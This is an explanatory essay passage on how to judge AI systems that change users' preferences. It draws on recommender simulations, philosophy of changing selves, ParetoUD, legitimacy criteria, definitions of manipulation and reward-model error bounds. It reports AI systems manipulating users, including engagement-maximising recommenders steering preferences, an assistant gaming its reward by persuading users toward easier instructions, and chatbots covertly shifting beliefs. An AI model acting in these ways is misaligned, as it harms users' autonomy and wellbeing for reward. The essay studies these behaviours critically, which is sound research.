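The unpenalised long-horizon system produced the most engagement by drawing users towards one region of the preference space. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value under either their initial or their natural preferences. The penalty largely prevented this and raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. It also cut engagement by almost 30%, which a company might be less willing to accept than a researcher.

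The penalised system was trained to maximise that sum, so its higher total shows that the penalty can be optimised but not whether users would be better off. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and warn that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

A more practical test is whether the method works without direct access to the users. When the researchers trained both long-horizon systems entirely on the neural network's predictions, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15. These put the systems in the right order, but the estimate for the manipulative system, trained without the penalty, was more than twice the true value. Such estimates could badly mislead an evaluator who used them to decide whether a system was acceptable, rather than which of two was better.

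### When the baseline is a poor guide

Alice's case shows why natural change can be a bad standard. Without an assistant, she might well have abandoned her diet within a week. The natural-shifts standard would then have her assistant serve the preferences of the Alice who gave up, even though she asked for help sticking to the diet. "Natural" here only means that this agent didn't cause the change, which may still come from advertisers, other recommenders or persuasive friends. If a friend was going to make Bob a conspiracy theorist anyway, the standard would have the agent start showing him conspiracy content as soon as the friend would have succeeded.

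A defender can answer that the baseline is a way of assigning responsibility, and that someone can object to a company's software changing people without thinking natural change is good. Carroll and colleagues are similarly modest in the recommender study. They treat natural shifts as one item on an incomplete list of changes that are probably safe, and a large departure from the list as a reason to investigate. This works well for an audit, where a person can examine the departure and approve it, but less well as a training penalty, which discourages good and bad departures alike before anyone has examined them.

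Penalising every departure also prevents the agent from helping people improve the way a good tutor does. Since a cognitive state includes any belief that affects how a person evaluates the agent, the constrained standard can even forbid an assistant from telling Bob that a conspiracy theory is false. Designers could relax the standard by protecting only some parts of a person's mind, as Farquhar and colleagues do when they protect preferences but not loyalty. They describe choosing what to protect as a complicated ethical decision.

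It is also hard to define "without the agent" for a system that many people use all the time. Random recommendations are only a rough substitute for no recommender, because in the 2022 simulation they also moved users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the engagement-maximising systems. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used the preferences of someone who could take in all available content and fully control how her preferences developed, but nobody can collect data from such a person.

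The starting date matters here as it does for the initial-reward standard, because a prediction that starts today keeps any changes the platform has already made to a long-standing user's preferences. The recommender study therefore also outlines how to infer a user's original preferences from her later behaviour and then simulate the years she would have spent with a different system. The further back the evaluator goes, the more the verdict depends on the simulation. The evaluator can't check the simulation by experiment, since the same person can't live through both histories. Withdrawing the system from a random group of users would show average effects, but their friends would still be using it, and a world in which nobody had it might have different news, jokes and politics.

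Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define, and suggest that developers should be more cautious about influence where it is especially hard. But caution under the constrained standard can rule out useful help. The equation requires the two distributions to match exactly, and almost anything useful that an assistant does for someone will change what she later wants, if only slightly. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets the standard.

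Replacing the strict constraint with a penalty, as in the recommender study, lets the agent do more. The designer then has to decide how much engagement to give up to avoid a given change in a person, and the researchers chose the equal weights in that study rather than deriving them from its results. Carroll and colleagues' other proposal keeps inaction as the baseline but permits any influence that all of the person's possible selves would accept.

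## Judging by all of a person's selves together

The natural-shifts standard judges an agent by the self a person would have become without it. It ignores any self that the agent helped to bring about, even if the change was good. Two proposals count every self. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes a weighted sum of how much each self values an outcome. Carroll and colleagues let the agent act only if none of the person's possible selves would rate the result below inaction.

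### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew writes about decisions that change the person who makes them, such as his own decision whether to adopt a child. In his main example, Aneri can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and then value the police job at 10. If she took the conservation job, her values would stay the same.

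Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Let s be a complete description of how things might go. The group's utility for s is

U(s) = Σ αᵢ Uᵢ(s), summed over the selves who exist in s

Here Uᵢ(s) is how much self i values s, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The person takes the action with the highest expected U(s) under her current beliefs. Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α. The police job then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7. An evaluator can judge an agent in the same way, by scoring the whole trajectory with each self's reward function and taking the weighted sum.

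Pettigrew gives several reasons for this rule. If Aneri's present self decided everything, she could give up her current values only when doing so served them. If she combined only her selves' rankings of the options, she would ignore how strongly each self prefers one option to another. He combines the selves' utilities but not their beliefs. All the selves want to believe what is true, so none can complain if she relies on her best current information, but they can complain if she considers only what she wants now.

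Pettigrew uses a weighted average because a compromise shouldn't be further from the selves' views than necessary. If two selves value an outcome at 2 and 8, then 8 is a better compromise than 9 because it is closer to both. Any number from 2 to 8 is a weighted average of the two, and moving it towards one self moves it away from the other. Pettigrew extends this to any number of selves and outcomes, using the ordinary geometric measure of distance. If the combined utilities are not a weighted average of the selves' utilities, some alternative is closer to every self. The argument doesn't determine which weights to use.

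### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues call their proposal ParetoUD. For each cognitive state θ, let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when R_θ scores every step. The evaluator then proceeds in two steps:

1. Keep only the policies that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning that EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach.
2. From these, choose a Pareto-efficient policy. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy left after the first step is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one.

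The aim is to permit useful influence without having to specify which kinds are legitimate. A tutor or therapy chatbot may change people as long as every self rates the result at least as highly as having no system. Inaction always passes the first step, but the second step keeps the agent from choosing it when a better option is available. Each of the other seven objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared can select a policy that at least one self rates below inaction.

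### Teaching or persuading

The numbers below are invented for illustration. An agent can do nothing, teach a person something, or persuade her of it. She has two possible selves, A and B, and the evaluation counts both selves' preferences whichever option the agent takes.

| | Self A | Self B |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Teaching | 3 | 1 |
| Persuading | 10 | −2 |

With equal weights, teaching scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and persuading scores (10 − 2)/2 = 4, so the average favors persuading her. ParetoUD excludes persuading because B rates it below inaction. It selects teaching, which both selves rate above inaction.

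If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, teaching scores 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w, and persuading scores 10w − 2(1 − w) = 12w − 2. The scores are equal at w = 0.3, and persuading scores higher when w is above 0.3. An evaluator who uses the weighted sum and thinks teaching is right therefore has to explain why B should get more than 70% of the weight.

Multiplying B's scores by ten gives 10 for teaching and −20 for persuading. This doesn't change B's preferences, but with equal weights teaching now scores 6.5 and persuading scores −5. ParetoUD still selects teaching, because it compares B's scores only with each other.

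ParetoUD is less decisive if the agent can randomize between actions. The agent could persuade with any probability up to one third, and teach otherwise, without taking B's expected score below 0. All of these policies are Pareto efficient, since a higher chance of persuasion is better for A and worse for B. ParetoUD gives no way to choose among them. It also protects B only on average, so B still ends up with −2 if the agent persuades.

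### Putting selves on one scale

Combining the views of a person's selves resembles combining the views of different people, which economists have long studied. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of combining rankings can always meet three conditions. The conditions are that the method respects unanimous preferences, that no individual dictates the result, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two. As Pettigrew explains, Arrow worked with rankings because he thought nobody could guarantee that different people's utilities were on the same scale. If they are, a weighted average of the utilities can meet versions of all three conditions.

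Pettigrew measures a self's utilities by the gambles she would accept. He assigns any two numbers, such as 0 and 100, to her worst and best outcomes. If she is indifferent between a walk in the woods and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, the walk gets 60. Two other numbers would describe her preferences just as well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. To compare two selves, he therefore has to match both the zero and the unit of their scales.

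One suggestion is to set every self's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. But then a man who imagined worse nightmares would raise the utility of his lemon ice cream, because lowering the worst outcome moves everything between it and the best closer to 1. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining being each self in various situations and asking which combination of self and situation is preferable. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this reliably for changes such as becoming a parent, which are among the cases that matter most.

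He proposes comparing differences. Aneri might judge that she values one possible life more than she used to, and that the increase equals the difference in value she used to see between that life and a slightly worse one. Two such judgments about different lives are enough to put her earlier and later selves' values on the same scale. Making them is easier than reporting the absolute strength of a desire. However, Aneri has to remember accurately how much she used to want things, and an agent that changed her values may have distorted that memory too.

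Reward models don't supply these judgments. The gaps between their scores reflect how consistently a person chooses, so a self with firm opinions would get larger gaps than a hesitant self, whether or not she cared more about the outcome.

### How much weight the first self needs

Suppose Bob starts in θ_natural and the system either always shows him conspiracy content or never does. Over H steps, natural Bob rates always showing it at −100H and never showing it at 10H, while influenced Bob rates always showing it at 100H. If natural Bob has a weight of α and his influenced selves share the rest, always showing the content scores 100H(1 − 2α) and never showing it scores 10H. Never showing it therefore scores higher whenever α is above 0.45, regardless of H.

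The protection disappears if Bob has a different self at each step and all of them count equally, because natural Bob's weight is then only 1/H. Converting him scores 100H − 200, the same as under real-time reward, so the two standards give the same result.

Developers may also set weights without meaning to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite Pettigrew's account as part of the case against freezing people's preferences. Each assistant in their simulation updates its estimate of the user's values, M, by the rule

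new M = (1 − λ) × old M + λ × the user's current values

If λ is 0.1, the user's latest self gets 10% of the weight, the one before gets 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. This rule averages values rather than utilities and leaves out future selves, but a designer who chooses λ still decides how quickly the weight shrinks for earlier selves.

Once the system has converted Bob, natural Bob is in the past, so giving him 45% of the weight gives past desires a great deal of influence. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes this look odd. Parfit imagines that for fifty years he wants above all to help save Venice, even if he later stops caring. Then a new passion takes over and he does stop caring. If his desires count equally whenever he has them, and lasting desires count for more, he may have to keep paying into the Venice fund for the rest of his life. In the passage that Carroll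 and colleagues adapted for Derek, Parfit also describes wanting, from the age of 7 to 24, to be a poet whatever he later wanted. He no longer wants to write poems, though he thinks no less of poetry, and he expects most people to deny that he still has a strong reason to write them.

Some desires raise no puzzle when they fade, because the person wanted to act on them only if they lasted. For example, someone might plan to swim when the moon rises if they still feel like it. Alice's first request didn't depend on her desire lasting, because she told her assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she asked for later.

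Parfit also asks why future desires should count before they arrive if past desires can stop counting because they are past. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man who values risk and spontaneity expects to value security and status in twenty years. To treat both sets of values equally, the young man might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his middle-aged self, even if he thinks that self's values are worthless. Parfit concludes that when desires rest on values or ideals, people should give priority to the values they hold now. An agent that followed this advice would relearn the person's preferences at every step, which doesn't help Bob once he has been converted.

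Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires that people no longer care about. A defender of the weighted sum can also give past selves a small weight, so that an old passion for Venice counts without dominating. But a small weight wouldn't protect natural Bob. A better reply uses Parfit's own exception, which is that people who regard a change in their ideals as a corruption should give more weight to what they used to value. That would justify a large weight for natural Bob, provided the evaluator can show that his change was a corruption.

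Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that she should choose by how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about it if she led the other life instead. The weighted sum also ignores attitudes toward lives not led. Aneri the police officer would value the conservation job at only 1, but the sum leaves this number out because that self doesn't exist if Aneri takes the conservation job.

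This is plausible for marriage, where either choice leaves her with a life and an opinion of it. For Bob, it seems to favour conversion, since he would approve of his converted life for almost all of it. Voorhoeve points out that people also care about having the preferences they want to have. Natural Bob doesn't want to become someone who enjoys conspiracy content, and an account of his welfare could include that wish. But Voorhoeve also argues that such wishes can change too, and that judging such a change by how well the future wishes would be satisfied leads to serious difficulties.

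### Selves that are easy to please

An agent that changes people helps determine which selves will exist to judge the result, whereas the voters in an election exist whoever wins. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes the underlying problem. If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, someone can satisfy her by giving her the apple or by making her prefer the banana. A rule that counts only satisfaction permits both, although people usually assume that satisfying preferences means giving people what they already prefer.

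The weighted sum can even favour influence that every self opposes. In the earlier example, the person's ordinary self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while her altered self gives them 25 and 20. If her present and later selves have equal weight, leaving her alone scores an average of 5, because both selves are ordinary. Influencing her scores an average of 10, because her present self gives it 0 and her later, altered self gives it 20. The altered self also prefers inaction, but its 25 points don't count because that self exists only if the agent influences her.

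This is also why the zero of each scale matters. In a fixed group, adding 20 points to every score one member gives raises all options equally and changes no decision. Here the 20 points count only if the agent creates the altered self, so they favour creating it. Pettigrew could reply that if the scales match, the altered self does value even the influenced life more highly. His formula also allows different weights in different possible futures, so an evaluator could give less weight to selves that the agent produced. But reducing the weight of every such self would also penalise good teaching, so the evaluator would need a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

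Pettigrew has since applied his account to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. A common test is whether people approve of a nudge afterwards, but they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Combining the views of several selves at least prevents the later self from deciding alone. Whether this solves the problem depends on how much weight each self gets, as in Bob's case.

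### What every self would accept

Under ParetoUD, the agent gains nothing by creating an easily pleased self, because the person's other selves can still veto its actions. The agent leaves the person in the last example alone, since both of her selves prefer that. ParetoUD also protects Bob whichever self he starts as. Natural Bob rates even one showing of conspiracy content below inaction, so showing it fails the test. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the agent does nothing and he returns to θ_natural. But Diana's case has the same numbers, so her trainer may never nudge her to exercise.

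The first step of the test covers every cognitive state that some policy could produce, so even selves who never come to exist have vetoes. A self who would exist only if the agent did something terrible could block a policy that all the more likely selves would welcome. The more ways an agent can change someone, the more vetoes it may face. An evaluator could exclude far-fetched selves, but would then have to decide how to tell which ones those are.

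Unanimous approval can also rest on contradictory beliefs. In an example from Pettigrew, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura would rate the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni would rate them the other way round. Each is 75% confident it is the kind she likes, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going and 0 from staying home. They agree to go, but whichever film it is, their average rating will be −1. Pettigrew argues that a group needn't follow a shared preference when its members hold it for conflicting reasons. A person's selves could likewise all approve of an agent's policy because of contradictory beliefs, since a cognitive state includes beliefs as well as wants.

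Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes their test, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all. That is good advice for a system that can only show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing, but it is less helpful for a personal trainer, because a trainer who could never overrule a tired client would be of little use to Diana.

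## Judging how preferences change instead of how well they are satisfied

ParetoUD forbids Diana's trainer to nudge her, whether by encouraging her honestly or by shaming her into exercising, because it depends only on how her selves score the result. None of the other standards so far depends on how an agent changed a person's preferences either, though some depend on whether it did. Several philosophers and AI researchers think an evaluator should judge how a change came about, and that no snapshot of someone's preferences, early or late, can replace that judgement.

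### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Premise one*, part of a series of essays on this idea, Ammann (2023) argues that people's values really change. Her next essay compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

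All three end up liking jazz, so someone who objects only to Elsa's change must be objecting to how it happened. Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, borrowing a term that political philosophers apply to institutions' procedures. She proposes judging legitimacy by how far the person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel meets both criteria. Elsa may have freely chosen to go to the first meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology. Finley falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but they watched passively, and the company had designed the system mainly to make money.

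The two criteria can conflict. When Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, she determines the process herself but gives up the power to stop it. Similarly, one reader of the essay argued that a person can sensibly decide to cross a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann sees the appeal of the example and accepts that her standard would forbid some changes for the better, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she thinks giving up legitimacy would risk something much worse. Accepting that limit seems reasonable for AI systems, because if an agent is allowed to change people whenever the result is good, someone has to decide in advance which results are good.

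### The values behind a preference

Tan and colleagues argue that a snapshot of preferences is a poor standard even before anything changes it. A preference says only that one option ranks above another. The reasons behind it involve richer concepts, such as health or beauty, which both describe things and evaluate them. They model a decision in three stages:

1. The person evaluates the options by each relevant value separately. Alice might rate a burger highly for taste and badly for health.
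2. She weighs the values against each other in that context, as far as she can. Some options may remain incomparable.
3. She acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

On this model, Alice's request for fast food might come from the same values as her original request, weighed differently at the end of a bad day. Or she might have stopped caring about her health. A reward model fitted to her choices would show the same reversal in both cases, though a friend would probably respond differently to each.

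Some preferences change because a person learns something, and an assistant could handle those changes by serving the better-informed preferences. But values also change through drift, an act of will, or adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and then the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim at the "normative ideal of a good assistant" instead of at its user's preferences. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what the user wants or pretend to know the answer when a choice is hard. It can put the user's values before their immediate requests. It lets those values grow through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them, and it may refuse to harm other people. They leave the details for society to negotiate.

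They argue that developers already do something like this. An annotator who marks an answer as helpful or truthful is applying a standard for assistants, not reporting what she personally wants. The proposal still needs an account of legitimate change, because a good assistant has to know which ways of changing someone are acceptable. But it lets what is acceptable depend on the assistant's role, just as it depends on a person's role.

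The paper also describes a technical form of the problem, in which an assistant rewarded for carrying out its current instructions can earn more reward by persuading the user to give easier ones. A possible remedy is an agent that ranks outcomes under any fixed sequence of instructions but has no preference between sequences. It would work at each task but have no reason to steer the user towards a different one. Tan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build such agents at scale.

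### A tutor, a therapist and an advertiser

Suppose Diana comes to love running. This might be because a tutor taught her how to train, because a therapist she was seeing about her low mood helped her try it, or because a running-shoe advertiser made her ashamed of her body. Philosophers have developed several ideas relevant to whether some of these ways of changing her preferences are better than others.

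Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* distinguishes ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are about what to desire. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. If Diana on her couch wishes she wanted to run, the tutor, the therapist and the advertiser would all give her a desire she wanted to have. Natural Bob presumably has no wish to want conspiracy content. Second-order desires can therefore distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though Carroll and colleagues' model represents both with the same numbers.

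They don't tell the advertiser apart from the tutor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that these theories ignore where a desire came from, so an addict who doesn't object to his addiction counts as governing himself. Rival theories require that a person be able to reconsider her motives in light of reasons, or of her other beliefs and desires. Under these theories, someone whose upbringing left her unable to question her attitudes would be under the control of whoever indoctrinated her. By this test, the tutor and the therapist do nothing wrong if Diana could still decide that running isn't for her. The advertiser may pass too, unless her shame is so strong that she can no longer think clearly about stopping.

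People may also adapt their preferences to what they can get. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this adaptation, which people don't control, from deliberately training oneself to want what is available. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), worries about people who have learned from deprivation to expect little. She judges their lives by what they are able to do and be, such as being healthy and educated, rather than by how satisfied they are.

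Suppose Diana wanted to join a dance class but couldn't afford it. A therapist might openly help her make peace with that and enjoy running, a deliberate change. An advertiser might profit from the same disappointment without her noticing. A tutor who showed her a free dance class as well as a running route would widen her options before she settled on one. Under Nussbaum's approach, the price of the class would also matter. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the related concern that an AI agent acting for a person might pursue her stated goal while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. Satisfying the resulting preference wouldn't show that she was flourishing.

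L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses larger changes, such as having a child or, in her thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have known beforehand and changes what they care about, so they can't choose it by working out how well it would satisfy them. Paul suggests that they decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Running is probably too small a change to count, but Derek's becoming a poet might be large enough. If running did change Diana this deeply, neither the tutor nor the therapist could tell her in advance what her new life would be like, but both could admit that and let her try a little first. An advertiser who promised her a wonderful new life would be claiming to know something he couldn't.

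Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a slower process, in which someone works towards a value that she only partly grasps. Daniel's weeks of listening are an example. Ammann reads Paul as treating transformation as something that rational people undergo, and credits Callard with showing that it can be a rational process. A good tutor helps an aspiring runner see for herself what is worthwhile in running, and a therapist can do the same for a client who came looking for a change. In the advertiser's case, Diana does no such work and just finds that she wants to run. But aspiration doesn't guarantee good treatment. A beginner can't yet tell good teaching from bad, so a cult could exploit Daniel's curiosity too.

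### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into a control problem, which is the problem of steering something whose state changes over time. Here the state includes the person. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to other ends, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. In their model, θₜ contains only these preferences, and a separate variable, bₜ, contains her beliefs. With xₜ for the state of the world, the model is

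(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The agent's policy picks the action aₜ. The system's designers control the last variable, mₜ, which is how the system presents options and collects feedback. Separating aₜ from mₜ helps an evaluator tell whether a learned policy or a design decision changed someone's preferences.

The agent maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, but may use only policies that meet five requirements. The case of Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she ate badly and felt fine about it, is a good test of these requirements.

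**Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, xₜ, bₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how far the layers recommend incompatible actions, γ can give later conflicts less weight, and ε_coh is the maximum total conflict allowed. Kanwal and Tran have in mind someone who works such long hours to support her family that she neglects them, and who would do better to revise the goal. But the formula measures only disagreement between layers. Alice's assistant would score well on it, because soothing her weakens her values and so reduces their conflict with her cravings.

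**Reflective endorsement** requires D_refl(ξ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl, where D_refl is the person's dissatisfaction with the trajectory ξ, judged by her preferences θ_T at the final time T. Alice is satisfied at T, so the assistant passes. This requirement has the same weakness as the final-reward standard.

**Bounded influence** compares the person with how she would have developed under a baseline policy π₀:

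Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here d is a measure of distance. The gap Δ(t) may never exceed δ_max, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a budget B. The baseline could be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor for an educational system. Alice's assistant might also pass this test if she would have abandoned her diet without the assistant.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit how fast a system changes someone, but their formula limits how far she is from the baseline at each moment, however slowly she got there. The formula also compares averages, so it can permit a small chance of a complete change. If natural Bob counts as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, an agent that takes a one-in-ten chance of converting him creates a gap of only 0.1, which a limit of 0.1 would permit.

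**Epistemic integrity** covers the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The expected error in each of them must not grow from one step to the next:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

Alice's assistant would break this rule if it soothed her by making her underestimate the danger to her health. The rule applies to what she believes rather than what the assistant says, so misleading her with carefully chosen truths would also break it. But if she understands the danger and has merely stopped caring, the assistant has not broken the rule. The rule may also be too strict for teaching, since a good lesson can confuse a student before it helps.

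**Empowerment under uncertainty** means that an agent unsure of what a person wants should preserve her options, including her ability to revise her beliefs and preferences. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this, but they mention that researchers often measure empowerment by the mutual information between actions and outcomes, which is roughly how much someone's choices affect what happens next. A measure based on outward options would miss what happened to Alice, because she can still order a salad. A measure of her ability to reconsider might detect it.

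### Defining manipulation

"Bounded against manipulation" is part of Kanwal and Tran's aim, but a limit on the size of a change doesn't identify manipulation, which can be slight. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, analyse it through four features:

- **Incentives.** Influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
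- **Intent.** The system's behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning about how the influence will serve some objective. This doesn't require consciousness.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves her worse off, for example compared with what would have happened without it.

Systems often have some of these features without the others. A program that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe and must act on it to be useful, but the students benefit and may have asked for the change. A system that tries random actions during training might unintentionally influence someone in a covert and harmful way that increases its reward. A language model might imitate manipulative passages from the internet even though its objective never rewarded it for affecting anyone.

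Manipulation and harm also don't always occur together. Making organ donation the default increases registrations by relying on people's inertia, and many would call the result good. Others would say that bypassing people's deliberation harms them even when the result is good. Graphic smoking warnings may give smokers no new information, but they appeal to emotion openly, and it isn't clear that they manipulate anyone.

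Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. If a person knows about the influence and agrees to it, they call it persuasion, and if she knows but doesn't agree, they call it coercion. It is hard to say what she has to know. Hardly anyone understands how a recommender works, so in one sense nearly all its influence is covert. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), covertness is a useful proxy for manipulation, but relying on it sometimes backfires.

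*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her. This definition covers a chatbot that secretly promotes a sponsor's products, but it would exclude Diana's advertiser even though he exploits her shame, because everyone knows he wants to sell shoes. A definition based on deception, pressure and exploiting weaknesses would count him as a manipulator, but an evaluator would then have to decide which feelings are weaknesses.

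### Whose idea of legitimacy?

Critics can reply that "legitimate" just means "acceptable to the evaluator". An evaluator who likes exercise may see Diana's trainer as encouraging, while one who doesn't may see him as a bully. Asking the public doesn't settle the disagreement. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users. Respondents often wanted AI to be neutral, but among those who named a source of bias, some complained of a Western or "white male eurocentric" outlook and others of a "woke/liberal" one.

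The best reply is that people can agree about a process while disagreeing about its result. Someone who hates jazz and someone who loves it can both see that the cult wronged Elsa. Kanwal and Tran add that every system that affects preferences already embodies such judgements, and that their framework at least makes them explicit. They admit that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

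These replies work well for Elsa and Daniel but less well for Finley, and much of what recommenders do to people looks more like Finley's case than Elsa's. Evaluators will probably have to make contestable judgements in such cases, so it matters who appoints them and whether users can challenge their decisions.

### Endorsement that the agent produced

A person's approval of her own desires may itself result from influence. Requiring a third-order desire to endorse that approval doesn't help, because a manipulator could produce that desire too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* records that Frankfurt responded to worries about this regress of higher-order desires by appealing first to a person's decisive commitments and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance. But a successfully manipulated person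 may feel no restlessness or resistance either.

Some evidence suggests that approval is a poor guide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The researchers note that this might reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant and not just a short-term preference.

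Defenders can accept that legitimate values are subject to outside influence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* notes that nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required freedom from such influence, and suggests that a person need only be able to assess her values critically. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention a more practical approach of asking users beforehand how they would like to change and afterwards whether they approve. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, though its commercial interests may conflict with their answers.

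Asking at both times would protect natural Bob, who would refuse at the outset. It would help Diana only if she wanted to become more active, which is arguably right. It works less well when an earlier system has already influenced the person, or when nobody could describe the change in advance. Giving the person a real chance to stop along the way would add some protection, provided the agent hadn't weakened their ability to use it.

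### Measuring legitimacy

Nobody has yet shown that an evaluator can measure these things reliably. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to divide preferences into layers, which distances to use, where to set the limits and which baseline to choose. They report no experiments, and the preferences and beliefs in their model are hidden variables that a system has to infer from behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues come closer to a working measure. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations. The most common severe problem, signs of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. For value judgements, they used the tool to find users who handed moral questions over to the assistant. But users' own values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers also say that deferring to someone isn't necessarily disempowering,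 so a conversation in which a person sensibly takes advice could still receive a high rating. In a few cases the evidence was more direct. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses a simpler measure, the shift in a user's beliefs during a conversation. This is easy to collect, but a good tutor shifts beliefs too. Auditors can reasonably use measures like these to choose which conversations to examine. Using them as a training target would be riskier, because an agent could learn to change people in ways the measures don't detect.

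## How far learned reward models miss what people want

Learned reward models carry the same risk as measures of legitimate change, since an agent trained on one can exploit whatever it misses. Suppose developers fit a reward model to Alice's answers, and an evaluator uses it to score her assistant. The score can be wrong in three ways:

- **Wrong self.** The model describes one Alice, but the evaluator should have consulted another.
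- **Poor learning.** The model misdescribes the Alice who gave the answers.
- **Ageing.** The model described her correctly at the time, but she has changed since.

Together, these make up the specification error. More answers reduce the error from poor learning and fresh answers reduce the error from ageing, but neither settles which version of Alice's preferences the evaluator should use. A model could reproduce R_influenced perfectly and still be off by 200 points, by natural Bob's standards, every time the system shows him conspiracy content.

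### How the errors add up

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the right reward function, and J̃(π) its total under the proxy. Suppose the two functions never differ by more than ε on any step. Over H steps, J and J̃ then differ by at most εH for every policy. Let π\* be the best policy under the right function and π̂ the best under the proxy:

1. J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) − εH, because the proxy overrates π̂ by at most εH.
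2. J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π\*), because no policy scores higher than π̂ under the proxy.
3. J̃(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − εH, because the proxy underrates π\* by at most εH.

Together, these give J(π̂) ≥ J(π\*) − 2εH, so π̂, the policy the proxy selects, falls short of π\* by at most 2εH. The factor of 2 appears because the proxy may overrate π̂ and underrate π\* at the same time.

Ageing adds a term that grows faster. Suppose each step should answer to the person's preferences at that step, and that by step t their reward function has moved by at most δt from the one the developers learned. The error at step t is then at most ε + δt. Adding this up from t = 0 to t = H − 1 and doubling gives 2εH + δH(H − 1). As an illustration, take ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, with every step scored between 0 and 1:

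| Steps (H) | Poor learning, 2εH | Ageing, δH(H − 1) | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 999 | 1,019 |

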